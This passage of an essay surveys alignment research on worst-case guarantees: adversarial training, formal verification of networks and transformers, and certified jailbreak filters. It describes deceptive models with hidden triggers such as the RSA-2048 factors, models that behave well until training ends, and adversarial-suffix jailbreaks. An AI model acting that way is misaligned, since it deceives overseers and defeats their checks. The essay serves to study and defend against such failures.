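Some alignment researchers cared about proofs because they worried that a system could do well throughout training and then, on some rare input, do something nobody can undo. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, made this case in a February 2018 blog post. He thought the difficulty of getting good worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons alignment might be impossible for AI built with methods like today's. He also described himself as an outsider to the techniques he was discussing.

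### The argument from rare failures

Christiano argued that a powerful system that fails catastrophically may quickly cause irreversible damage, so its developers may have no chance to learn from the failure. In a May 2016 post, he had defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example was a driverless car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

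Good average performance doesn't rule out rare disastrous failures. If a model behaves disastrously on one input in a billion, 100 million training inputs will probably not include one, and training can't correct behaviour that doesn't occur during training. A model in wide use could still receive such an input before long, especially if the world changes or somebody searches for one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that learned systems are exploitable by default, even those that play games better than any human. By then, years of research on adversarial robustness had brought only modest progress.

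Christiano wanted to rule out only malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to pursue a goal nobody intended. He considered this narrower aim important to his optimism, and he didn't hope to prevent every benign failure, meaning plain incompetence. A household robot that drops an unfamiliar vase fails benignly, while one that disables its off switch to finish the washing-up fails malignly.

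The distinction between benign mistakes and malign failures is not always clear. In one of Christiano's examples, a system predicts what a person wants and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search will favour strategies that exploit the error, and the result will be much like a malign failure. He hoped that corrigible systems would make the distinction clearer, but called this hope highly speculative.

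He also assumed that the model would have an overseer much smarter than itself, which could recognise a malign failure from the input and output. He wanted to build this overseer by *amplification*, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of an AI. The goal was then to train a model that never gives an output the overseer would judge catastrophic, whatever the input.

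Christiano saw three ways to pursue this goal: adversarial training, transparency and verification. He expected to need a combination. He pointed to Goodfellow and colleagues for adversarial training, and to Reluplex and a paper on certified defences for verification. He did not mention the Berkeley agenda, and DeepMind's statement appeared a year after his post.

### A judge in place of a formula

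Verification requires a specification, and nobody can write a formula for "catastrophically bad". At first sight, Christiano thought, this looked like a problem that no amount of research could fix. His way round it was to use the overseer's judgement as the specification. If M is the model and J is the judge, the property to prove is

J(x, M(x)) = "acceptable" for every input x.

In Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), which builds on Christiano's ideas, the judge should only have to decide whether an output is acceptable, not whether it is the best one. Honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest both count as acceptable. Acceptability must be defined so that people can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average, and so that requiring acceptable behaviour does not make the original task much harder.

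The judge must also assess decisions, not just outcomes. In his 2016 post, Christiano wanted the judge to call a course of events catastrophic only if the system had made a terrible decision in a situation it could reasonably be expected to handle. Mobileye made a similar choice with its rule that a car must never cause a collision.

A verifier can't compute with a human overseer, which is a physical process, so developers would have to train a model of the overseer. Christiano acknowledged that this shifts the problem to that model, but he still saw an advantage. The model can be very slow because it doesn't have to run while the system is in use. Verification could then transfer the reliability of a slow model to a fast one.

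Amplification might extend this. If developers have a trustworthy model of one person's judgement, they can combine many copies of it into a stronger overseer, verify a new model against that overseer, and repeat. How to get the first trustworthy model remains unsolved. Christiano suggested making this easier by starting with a small range of questions, weaker models, or a simple explicit core of reasoning instead of a person.

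A proof that the judge J accepts every output of the model M would cover inputs that no tester had tried. It would rule out a hidden trigger that makes M produce an output J would reject, which no amount of sampling could do. But it would not show that J's judgments are right. If J approves a plan to move a hospital's backup generators because it overlooks the patients on ventilators, M could propose that plan without violating the proven property.

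Training makes this weakness worse. Even if J is wrong about only one random output in a million, developers would keep changing M until J no longer flagged any bad behaviour, and some of those changes might only move the behaviour to where J misses it. J is also a learned system and may have adversarial examples. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes this point about alignment proposals in general, most of which depend on helper systems to train or check the main one.

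If the judge is too strict and rejects everything doubtful, the proof remains valid for the outputs it accepts, and the only drawback is that some good ones are lost.

Christiano also worried that neural networks might be too complex to verify. He thought the approach was "not clearly doomed" if developers could train the model to be easy to verify and the model satisfied the property by a comfortable margin. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind showed that such training can work, though only for verifying robustness to small changes in images.

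Christiano also had a more speculative idea, verification without a specification. A relaxation of a network, like the one in DeepMind's proofs, includes combinations of values that no real input could produce. He proposed extending the judge to assess these impossible combinations and training an adversary to search among them. The adversary's task would be easier because it would have more combinations to choose from. He expected the result to have "a subtle statistical interpretation" rather than be a traditional certificate.

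### Failures that no tester can set off

Adversarial training doesn't require a proof. In Christiano's version, the adversary looks for inputs on which the judge objects to the model's behaviour, and the developers train the model on those inputs. This resembles the Berkeley group's counterexample loop, but Christiano described it in May 2016, before the Berkeley paper appeared.

In theory the loop removes every catastrophe if the model can learn and the adversary searches everything, but a complete search takes exponential time. Christiano gave a hypothetical example in which the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The sixteenth would then take 18 hours, the twenty-fifth more than a year and the thirtieth 34 years. The world is much more complex than any training procedure, so it would eventually trigger failures that the adversary had not found.

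Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training on a language model. One network suggested ways to continue a story, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Daniel Ziegler, who worked on the project, explains it in the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) and credits Christiano with the view of alignment behind it. Adversarial training increased the time contractors needed to find a mistake from 13 to 26 minutes with a special tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The researchers could also make the classifier very strict without noticeably making the stories worse, which supports the idea that a model can be made to behave acceptably without losing much performance. But the goal was to have no failures, and people could still find one in under an hour.

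Some failures may be impossible to find by searching for inputs, even for an adversary that understands the model completely. For example, a model could behave perfectly unless its input contains an order digitally signed with a certain secret key, in which case it carries out the order, however harmful. Anyone can check such a signature with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. A tester could therefore find the public key in the model and work out the whole rule but still be unable to write an input that triggers it, while the owner of the secret key could trigger it at any time.

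Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Checking factors is easier than finding them. It's easy to check that 83 × 97 is 8,051, but harder to start from 8,051 and find 83 and 97. Nobody had found the factors of RSA-2048 when Christiano and Hubinger were writing, so the model would have passed any adversarial test of that time, but it could fail once somebody published them.

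A sound verifier could never prove that such a model always behaves well, because the model does misbehave on some input. The verifier might run for years or return "unknown", and a cautious developer would then not deploy the model. But an incomplete verifier also returns "unknown" for many harmless models.

### Searching over descriptions

Hubinger wanted to deal with such cases without having to produce the input. He did the work at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano, who contributed both the basic method and the RSA-2048 example. The only DeepMind work he cites on why the problem arises is an analysis by Pedro Ortega and others of how systems can learn to learn, and he does not draw on the verification team's work.

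A model might acquire a trigger even if nobody put one there. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Hubinger distinguishes the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, from the objective that a model learns to pursue. *Outer alignment* means getting the loss function to match what people want, and *inner alignment* means getting the learned objective to match the loss function. If inner alignment fails, a capable model might behave well during training only to avoid modification, then pursue its own objective once it can tell that training is over. Its trigger could be any reliable sign that training has ended, such as the date or, in an extreme case, the factors of RSA-2048.

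If a model misbehaves purely at random, testing can give some assurance. Suppose it has behaved acceptably n times in training and will act m times in use, under exactly the same conditions. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in use is

m / (n + m + 1).

After a million acceptable actions in training, the probability of at least one unacceptable action is about 1 per cent over the next 10,000 actions and 50 per cent over the next million. To keep the risk low, the model must therefore act far less often in use than in training. These estimates do not hold if the model can tell training from use. Hubinger found that the odds improve considerably if it would take several unacceptable actions, rather than one, to cause a disaster.

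For a model with a trigger, the adversary supplies a description of a situation, which Christiano had called a *pseudo-input*. One example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", which anybody can write without knowing the factors. A pseudo-input never has to become a real input, unlike the Berkeley group's scene descriptions, which a renderer had to turn into images.

Christiano wanted to restrict which descriptions the adversary could use. Otherwise it could simply write "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone", and no model could behave well in a situation defined by its own misbehaviour. Hubinger allowed any description α but took into account how likely it is to come true:

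P(unacceptable) ≈ max over α of P(α) × P(unacceptable | α).

If the factors have a 10 per cent chance of occurring during use, and the model would misbehave 95 per cent of the time when they appear, this description contributes 9.5 per cent. Training penalises the model by that amount until it loses the trigger. The killing-everyone description now adds almost nothing to a safe model's penalty, because misbehaviour is certain under that description but the description is very unlikely to apply during use. The formula can underestimate the danger if a model has several unrelated triggers and no single description covers them all.

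Hubinger proposes having an amplified version of the model, such as a person who can consult it, estimate the two probabilities. Because a deceptive model might mislead its own overseer, he suggests relying on older versions of the model that the developers already trust. If a problem appears, the overseer can search the model's training history for when it arose and restart training from just before that point.

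The overseer can't observe what the model does on an input nobody can produce, so it has to look inside the model. It might find that the model multiplies pairs of numbers in its input, compares the result with RSA-2048, and changes its behaviour if they match. Hubinger concludes that the proposal has little chance of working without this kind of transparency. Developers could try to achieve this transparency by inspecting a finished model, by rewarding transparency during training, or by choosing an architecture that is easier to understand.

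Hubinger's overseer treats a model as dangerous unless it is convinced that the model is safe, so it doesn't have to prove that an opaque model is dangerous. This helps against deception but makes it harder to meet another condition, that training can find a model that is competitive, acceptable and transparent enough to convince the overseer. Hubinger considered this condition the most critical. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had also preferred models whose failures are easy to find, but they meant easy to find with a fast search.

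*Latent Adversarial Training* presents a successor to the method in which the adversary changes the values inside the network. In the RSA-2048 case, it could switch on whichever unit signals that the factors have appeared. This may not work if the model spreads the check over many units in a form that nobody recognises. It could also penalise useful abilities, because a model that can predict what a criminal would do might look dangerous if the adversary connected that prediction directly to the model's actions.

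### Looking inside and proving

Christiano argued that looking inside a model might reveal malign failures. He reasoned that a model becomes intelligent through training, so a part that is never active during training can't do anything intelligent. A malign failure takes intelligence, so it must use parts that are active on ordinary training data. In the signature example, the model has to check every input for a signature, including harmless ones, and an inspector could notice the check. He was wary of training on whatever an inspector finds, since repeated rounds could remove only the failures people understand. If transparency revealed a possible catastrophe in a project whose methods were at all shaky, he would treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

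Filan (2019), in *Verification and Transparency*, argued that transparency and verification are closely related, though they may look like rival methods. By transparency he meant using tools to make clear how a system works. Both methods give people knowledge that depends on the facts about the system, so a transparency tool also lets its users verify things.

A verifier needs someone to state the property before it starts. A transparency tool instead produces something to study, such as source code or a picture of what a unit in a network responds to, which can help establish many properties. The user may notice something odd, check it, and then think of the next question. This matters a great deal for alignment because dangerous properties are hard to list in advance. For example, nobody would think to ask a verifier about RSA-2048, but someone who found that number inside a model would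 know what to check.

In some programming languages, labelling a function with the kinds of data it accepts and returns helps with both verification and transparency. The compiler uses the label to rule out some errors, and people can use it to understand what the function is for. When a commenter objected that the examples only showed transparency helping verification, Filan replied that verification also helps transparency, because proving many properties of a system gives people a picture of it. He agreed that such labels make the compiler reject some correct programs, but often saw that as an advantage. A developer who wants a network that people can inspect and verify may have to accept a similar restriction.

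Filan had spent only about half an hour of focused thought on the comparison, and he claimed only that the two are "sort of the same". He worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, which was also Seshia's university. CHAI had publicised an earlier post of his in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). He gives local robustness as an example of verification, but he discusses neither the Berkeley agenda nor DeepMind's. His motive was also different. In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, he says that he has no favourite way to build an aligned system and hopes that understanding will act as a filter that keeps dangerous ones out of use.

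Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has tried to combine the two methods. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (Hilton, 2024) describes ARC's research as an attempt to verify networks using mathematical explanations of how they work, rather than strict proofs. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* discusses how to estimate the probability that a team of testers would find a catastrophic input, even when that probability is so small that they never find one. ARC hopes to build an estimator that a model can't fool, then train the model until the estimated frequency of catastrophe is acceptably low.

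Suppose an inspector learns that a model misbehaves only when two internal signals are on together, and that each is on for one input in 10,000. If the signals are independent, the model misbehaves on one input in 100 million, and the inspector can calculate this rate without seeing the model misbehave. If the signals always occur together, the true rate is one in 10,000.

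## Why did other alignment researchers doubt the agendas?

Christiano wanted worst-case guarantees but had no formula for what they should guarantee, and other alignment researchers saw this gap as a reason to doubt verification altogether. The clearest disagreement dates from June 2019. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind explained in an interview why he was optimistic, and Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI, responded in his Alignment Newsletter, a regular digest of alignment research.

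### Kohli's comparison with software

In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Kohli compared machine learning to ordinary software. Operating systems crashed all the time in the 1980s and 1990s, but after two or three decades of work on testing and formal verification, people expect crashes to be very rare. Kohli thought machine learning could improve in the same way, and that this might be easier in one respect. A neural network repeats a few simple operations, whereas an ordinary program mixes many kinds, so it is easier to work out what each operation in the network does to a whole range of inputs.

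Wiblin suggested that Windows 98 stopped when it had a problem, while a machine learning system might carry on and do something harmful that nobody notices until later. Kohli replied that ordinary programs can also go wrong by carrying on, since some never halt, and that the underlying problem is the same. This doesn't fully answer Wiblin, because people usually notice when a program never halts, but they may not notice when a system keeps running and does the wrong thing.

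The comparison also supports a gloomier forecast than Kohli's. Ordinary software has become much less likely to fail by accident, but he acknowledged that attackers still find and exploit bugs in it despite decades of work.

### Shah's response

Shah liked the comparison and wrote that it had shaped much of his own thinking. When a reader asked what he had learned from it, he gave examples from program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to meet a user's specification. Students who want a program that sorts lists often write a specification that is too weak. If they ask only for output in ascending order, the computer can write a program that returns an empty list, or one that counts up from zero until the list is long enough. If they supply examples instead, it can write one that memorises the answers.

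The sorting specification is easy to repair, but Shah doubted that a similar repair exists for very capable AI, because mistakes there could be extremely harmful and nobody can formally specify what people want. Mistakes with traffic lights are also harmful, but he guessed that engineers could specify the safety constraints. McMillan's controller supports his guess, since one short rule about which lights may be green together excludes the worst accidents.

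Shah's point about the missing specification counts against verification, but how serious mistakes can be is a reason to want it. Chip designers use formal methods more than most programmers do, partly because a fault in a chip is so expensive to fix after sale.

Kohli had already called specification a "more critical problem" than verification, and Shah gave him credit for it. But Shah thought the lack of a specification made long-term safety qualitatively different from anything software engineers had faced. He believed Kohli would disagree, but wasn't sure why.

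The same reader asked Shah where Kohli had discussed learning specifications. Shah looked again and conceded that the interview was more about how expressive a specification language would have to be. He pointed instead to DeepMind's 2019 statement, which he had covered a few months earlier in issue 52, but he knew of no further details. The part of DeepMind's programme that addressed his main doubt was therefore the least developed.

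### Two fields that rarely met

Shah had read the work and formed an opinion, but more often the two fields didn't follow each other. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* linked to more than 300 articles, chosen from around 500, but barely touched on adversarial examples or assured autonomy. His main reason was that he hadn't been following those fields and couldn't have summarised them well. He gave the same reason for leaving out most work on interpretability, which Hubinger considered essential to alignment. The omission is therefore evidence that the fields were separate, not that Shah rejected the work. Still, anyone who relied on the review to keep up with safety research would have learned little about Berkeley's research on cars or DeepMind's research on proofs.

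The comments on the Kohli interview hint at a similar distance inside DeepMind. A reader was surprised that DeepMind's leaders seemed unfamiliar with, or unconvinced by, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's ideas, since the company was supposed to hold regular meetings with his institute at Oxford. Shah replied that, as far as he knew, the meetings involved the AGI safety team, which Kohli wasn't on. The reader answered that the two teams worked closely and had plenty of chances to talk, though perhaps only about technical matters.

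### Dougherty's assessment

In June 2020, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which had published Kohli's interview, suggested that people might do a lot of good by becoming experts in formal verification. One hope was that they could prove that AI systems have the properties alignment requires. 80,000 Hours' *Formal verification expert* calls the path "potentially promising", says the organisation hasn't looked into it much, and links to criticism. One critic argued that anyone who wants proofs about alignment should use ordinary mathematics, which is more abstract and takes far less effort. Formal verification is good at catching bugs in how an idea is implemented, but this critic didn't think such bugs were the core of the problem.

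Quinn Dougherty, who enjoyed writing machine-checked proofs, examined in 2021 whether formal verification could help make AI safe and ended up pessimistic. Shah (2021), in *How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, summarises the argument. Somebody may write a specification of safe AI that a computer can check, somebody may write one in mathematical or philosophical terms that nobody manages to make computable, or nobody may ever write one. Formal verification helps only in the first case, which hardly anyone seemed to expect.

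Dougherty had looked for an exception in *Human Compatible*, a book by Stuart Russell, the head of CHAI, who wants AI to be "provably beneficial". Russell sketches the kind of theorem he would eventually like to prove: a machine with certain components and learning algorithms will, with very high probability, behave almost as well for humans as any machine with the same physical and computing resources could. Dougherty objected that somebody must still choose how high the probability has to be. The book also doesn't explain how software developers would turn Russell's principles into something they could check. Dougherty concluded that it offered no useful role for an expert in formal verification.

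A specification might also come too late. In Dougherty's fictional example, researchers solve the main technical problems of alignment in 2035, and companies start selling products based on the solution within a few years. Nobody publishes a formal specification of the method until 2043. By then, unverified versions are running much of the economy, and nobody acts on the paper. If the specification had appeared in 2036, engineers could have set a standard before the products spread. Even then, someone would have had to persuade developers to adopt it, which Dougherty considered the step most likely to fail. Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, had conceded in 1995 that the world didn't suffer much from the kind of problem his field had set out to solve.

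Shah gave no opinion in his summary, but he did in the comments. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software testing tools, suggested that writing safety properties as code is useful even without proofs, because it makes people think more clearly and lets a computer search for counterexamples. Shah replied that this seemed "not that helpful", because clean safety properties aren't available. He was enthusiastic about a variant in which a system learns a model of the safety properties, instead of people writing them by hand. Developers would treat the model as good but imperfect, and testers would look for violations of it. This is close to Christiano's learned judge and to what Kohli and colleagues had hoped for.

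### Can anyone write the specification?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought alignment researchers had given up on specifications too easily. In 2021 he called their wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that such clever people had ever made. A year later he wrote that they should sit down and write a specification, however painful that was. He pictured hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and error tolerances for various application areas. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, quotes Achiam and replies to him in *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*.

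From 2015 to 2021, Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. According to Byrnes, such engineers know exactly what their device must do and in what conditions. They build models that predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts, then compare the predictions with a great deal of test data. If the device survives a vibration test but shakes twice as much as the model predicted, the engineers still have a problem, because they don't understand the device as well as they thought.

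Byrnes argues that this approach fails at the first step for artificial general intelligence. He imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody in 1994 could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. The AI would be valuable because it could work out what to do when nobody else knew, so nobody could list the right actions in advance.

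Byrnes nevertheless thinks AI needs the same discipline, because AI systems would have to behave well the first time they had a real opportunity to take power, just as the instrument had to work the first time it reached the sun's atmosphere. Starting with weaker systems doesn't remove the problem. If people feared that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, a successful test at a tenth of the yield would not show that the full-yield weapon was safe. Byrnes suggests that the specification might have to describe an AI's motives or disposition instead of its actions, but he doesn't know how anyone would write or test it. He also doubts that AI companies have the ability, the culture or the time for this kind of engineering.

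Achiam's proposal is most convincing for systems with a definite job. In his interview, Kohli gave the example of transcription. Machines transcribe speech quickly and quite accurately, but nobody would rely on one at a United Nations meeting where a mistake could start a war. A document stating the acceptable error rate for each use would be valuable, and it resembles the Berkeley group's advice to specify a whole system in its operating conditions. Byrnes's argument applies to a system that may have to do anything. Developers may not be able to avoid such systems by building only narrow tools because, as Hatfield-Dodds points out in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a user can ask a tool which action would be best and have a simple loop carry out each answer.

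### Would it be enough to forbid disasters?

Developers can write "the car must not hit anything" without a complete account of human wishes. Perhaps developers of general AI could likewise specify only what it must never do.

This works well if the harm has to pass through something that engineers control. Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its invoices, and requires

G [ payment sent ⇒ director has approved it ].

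A verifier can check this on the payment software alone. The agent can be any neural network, and the proof will hold even if the agent is retrained, much as SOTER's guarantee did not depend on the drone's main controller. But the agent could still send the director a misleading invoice. To prevent that, the company would need a rule against misleading people, and there is no formula for such a rule.

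Byrnes objects more generally that a clever AI will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, however long, if it obeys only the letter of the list. Nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys the spirit of such a list, and one that did would not need the list, because "Don't do bad things" would be enough.

The danger of a loophole depends on how the system chooses its actions. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to reach a goal, ten of them catastrophic, and the list forbids nine of the ten. A system that picks at random from the remaining 991 will choose the catastrophe about 0.1 per cent of the time, but a system that always picks the most effective plan will choose it every time if it is the most effective. A nearly complete list therefore protects well against blunders but may give almost no protection against a capable planner.

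Partial specifications also include modest checks on how a system works, such as Hatfield-Dodds's example that every number in a certain layer of a network should be finite. A violation shows that the system is not behaving as expected and may be unsafe, but passing the check does not imply safety. So developers can avoid formalising everything people want, but they still can't be sure they have listed every disaster.

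### Do the methods scale?

Even with a specification, researchers may be unable to prove that a program meets it. Dougherty noted that research on generating correct programs still dealt with what looked like toy problems, and that project size and available labour limit how much existing code anyone can verify.

Kohli answered in the interview that a verifier doesn't have to check inputs one at a time. A small image of a digit has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible images is 1,889 digits long. Checking them individually would, as he put it, take all the computation in the universe. Interval bounds instead enclose a vast set of images, just as four walls, a floor and a ceiling enclose the infinitely many points in a room.

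This answer is right about the number of inputs, but it doesn't address the size and structure of the network. In 2026 the best verifier still failed in many cases even on small transformers, so the objection has so far held up for large networks.

This objection is weaker against proofs about selected parts of a system. Dougherty gives the example of a bank that verifies that its password check leaks no information, without verifying the rest of its website. Such a proof can be very useful if it covers the part that matters most, but in a highly capable AI that part is probably the large network itself.

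### Are altered images the wrong threat?

Proofs about tiny changes to an image have no obvious connection to an AI that could endanger humanity. *The Case for Robustness* (2024) describes a common dismissal of the problem on the grounds that it looks unsolvable, that benchmark results are good, and that more capable models won't be fooled in this way. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that safety researchers often assumed the problem would solve itself.

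The objection is largely correct as a criticism of local robustness, and Kohli and colleagues themselves wanted to move beyond small changes to images. But adversarial images are also evidence of a more general weakness, that someone who searches for a learned system's failures can usually find them. *The Case for Robustness* cites jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to ignore its restrictions. If the model can run programs, a jailbreak may let an outsider run commands on someone else's computer, which security engineers treat as a critical threat.

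Byrnes has doubts about specifications, but he says in the comments on his essay that robustness is desperately needed. A car might be 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track, but 10 per cent reliable or worse in cold rain. He doesn't expect AI systems to cope with such changes until people understand the systems more deeply. A proof that covers only tiny changes in the input wouldn't provide that understanding, but the failures that led researchers to seek such a proof still matter.

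### What if the system works against its overseers?

Kohli warned about an adversary outside the system, but Shah worried mainly about the system itself. In the newsletter issue that carried his response to Kohli, Shah wrote that an AI seemed extremely unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident. He was much more concerned about an AI that intentionally works against people.

A sound proof rules out deliberate violations as well as mistakes, but only if its assumptions hold, and a system that works against its overseers has a reason to make them false. Unlike an ordinary car, a capable AI with bad aims might look for situations where the proof's model of the environment is wrong.

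Shah made his remark about a theorem by Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who was trying to prove guarantees for learning agents. Her theorem concerns environments with *traps*, which are states that permanently limit what an agent can achieve. An agent that explores may fall into a trap, while one that never acts is safe but gives up reward. If the best policy earns 2 points per step on average and doing nothing earns 0, an agent that does nothing falls about 2T points behind the best policy after T steps. Kosoy proved that an agent's average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero if it can hand decisions to an advisor that always avoids traps and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action.

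Kosoy replied that most intentional catastrophes can be seen as the result of ignorance. For example, an AI that tampers with a person's brain to get high rewards does so deliberately, but it doesn't understand that the rewards no longer measure what they should. The AI will avoid such corrupted states if it starts out believing that they may exist and the advisor never leads it into one. She also considered a hypothesis inside the AI that predicts accurately until it has a chance to cause disaster, then makes a false prediction. The AI's hypotheses would then disagree when the stakes are high, so the AI would ask the advisor what to do.

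Shah was not convinced. He imagined an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and builds a complicated gadget. The advisor does not realise that the gadget is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything it can reach into paperclips. Kosoy answered that a careful advisor wouldn't do anything complicated without understanding it, so the AI couldn't either. It would have to explain its plans in a shared diary, using only explanations that the advisor could have come up with. She acknowledged that this defence alone is not sufficient, because the AI could write down only the arguments for its plan.

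## How did the agendas fare after large language models arrived?

Both agendas developed around networks that recognise images or control machines. In 2020, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, almost 3,000 times as many as the largest networks the Berkeley group used for driving. A year earlier, Kohli and colleagues had found it extremely difficult to adapt software verification to networks with hundreds of millions of parameters.

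Language models were difficult to verify because of their outputs as well as their size. An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, whereas a language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, it can write 50,000¹⁰⁰ different 100-token answers, a number with 470 digits. Most requests have many good answers, and nobody has a formula that separates them from the bad ones.

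The Berkeley group recognised that language tasks, like perception, are hard to specify formally. Its remedy was to specify the behaviour of the whole system, such as a car's braking distance, but a chatbot has no comparable physical behaviour to specify. It also has no single task, since the same model may draft a contract in one conversation and answer a medical question in the next.

### Proofs about changed words

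DeepMind's team had tried its methods on text before models grew so large. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, trained small networks to judge whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. They wanted to prove that swapping in a few synonyms or typos (letters replaced by their neighbours on an American keyboard) could not change the answer.

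A few typos can change a sentence in only finitely many ways, so a tester can sometimes try them all. The sentence "you 've seen them a million times" has 2,951 versions with up to three typos, but the sentence with the most versions in the test set has more than 1.4 million.

Interval bounds avoid this counting, but they need a suitable starting region. A network represents each word as a list of numbers. If the verifier simply takes limits on each number, the region includes sentences in which every word has changed at once. Huang and colleagues found a tighter one. Let x be the original sentence and p₁, p₂ and so on its versions with a single change. A sentence with δ changes is

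x + (p₁ − x) + … + (p_δ − x),

which is the average of the δ points x + δ(pᵢ − x). Every such sentence therefore lies inside a shape whose corners are x and these stretched points. The first layer reaches its extreme values at corners, so the verifier evaluates it there and uses ordinary interval bounds for the remaining layers.

The table shows the results for film reviews with up to three typos. The last column comes from trying every allowed change.

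| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under every change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The adversarial row is some of the best evidence for DeepMind's agenda. An engineer who relied on the attack would have believed that the network withstood typos on three quarters of the sentences, when the true figure was about one quarter. Training with interval bounds closed the gap but lowered ordinary accuracy by about five percentage points. The networks also had only a few layers, and Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to loosen in deeper networks.

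Language models are also built differently. They are transformers, which compare every word with every other by multiplying computed values together. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented the first verifier for them. If x is at least l₁ and y is at least l₂, then (x − l₁)(y − l₂) cannot be negative, and so

xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂.

The right-hand side is linear, so the verifier can pass it on to later layers. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the formula gives a lower bound of only 0 for xy. That bound is nearly exact when both are 0.1 and the product is 0.01, but it is loose when both are 0.9 and the product is 0.81.

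These losses build up with each layer. Shi and colleagues altered the numbers for one word in a customer review and compared the distance they could certify with the distance to the nearest word that changed the answer. The certified distance averaged 48 per cent of the distance to that word with one layer, 14 per cent with two and 7 per cent with three. In the three-layer network, plain interval bounds certified a distance about 100 million times smaller than their method did. They left out BERT, a widely used language model of the time, because it was too challenging to verify tightly.

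Progress since then has been modest. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) adds a second lower limit based on the upper ends of the ranges. In the example it is x + y − 1, which gives 0.8 when both values are 0.9 but −0.8 when both are 0.1. The verifier blends the two limits and adjusts the blend for each multiplication until the proof succeeds or time runs out. The tests again altered one word in a review. On six-layer networks, the verifier certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as those certified by Shi and colleagues' method, which was still the standard of comparison after six years. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers. Liu and colleagues write that the verification of transformers is still "at a very early stage".

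### Certifying a filter

Researchers who wanted certificates for larger models mostly stopped trying to prove bounds on the network itself and instead proved guarantees about a procedure around it, as randomized smoothing does for images. Their main concern was jailbreaks. One 2023 attack added about 20 tokens of gibberish to a harmful request and made GPT-3.5 comply up to 84 per cent of the time.

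Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that an attacker who adds text to a harmful request has no reason to be subtle. Work on adversarial images usually assumes that the change is too small to notice, but someone who wants instructions for a bomb doesn't care if the prompt looks odd. The added text may even be longer than the request.

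Their procedure, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, a second model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt. When an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a request, one of these versions is the original, so the procedure is certain to reject the attacked prompt if the filter labels the original harmful.

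The number of versions depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table gives this number for a prompt of 30 tokens, up to 20 of which may come from the attacker.

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 411 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 1.05 billion |

In tests by Kumar and colleagues with scattered tokens, the filter took 0.3 seconds per prompt to allow for two tokens, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. The filter was based on DistilBERT, a small language model with about 66 million parameters, and ran on one graphics processor.

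The certified share of harmful prompts is the share that the filter catches when nobody attacks it. It was 92 per cent with Llama 2 and 100 per cent with DistilBERT. The DistilBERT filter may miss other kinds of harmful requests, however, because the 120 test prompts came from the same collection as the prompts used to develop it.

A filter that flagged every prompt would have perfect certified accuracy but would reject every safe prompt, so the share of safe prompts accepted also matters. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the procedure accepted 97 to 98 per cent of them. Some errors are hard to avoid because erasing the end of a safe prompt can make it look harmful, as when "How do I kill weeds?" becomes "How do I kill".

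The certificate covers only added tokens, so it doesn't apply if the attacker rewords the request, translates it or splits it across several messages. It also covers only the filter's verdict, so it offers no protection when a model responds harmfully to a request that the filter labels safe. Kumar and colleagues expected many users to do without the guarantee. They also offered a version without it that checks a random 30 per cent of the shortened prompts, which caught more than 90 per cent of attacks in 0.03 seconds.

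### Certifying a vote

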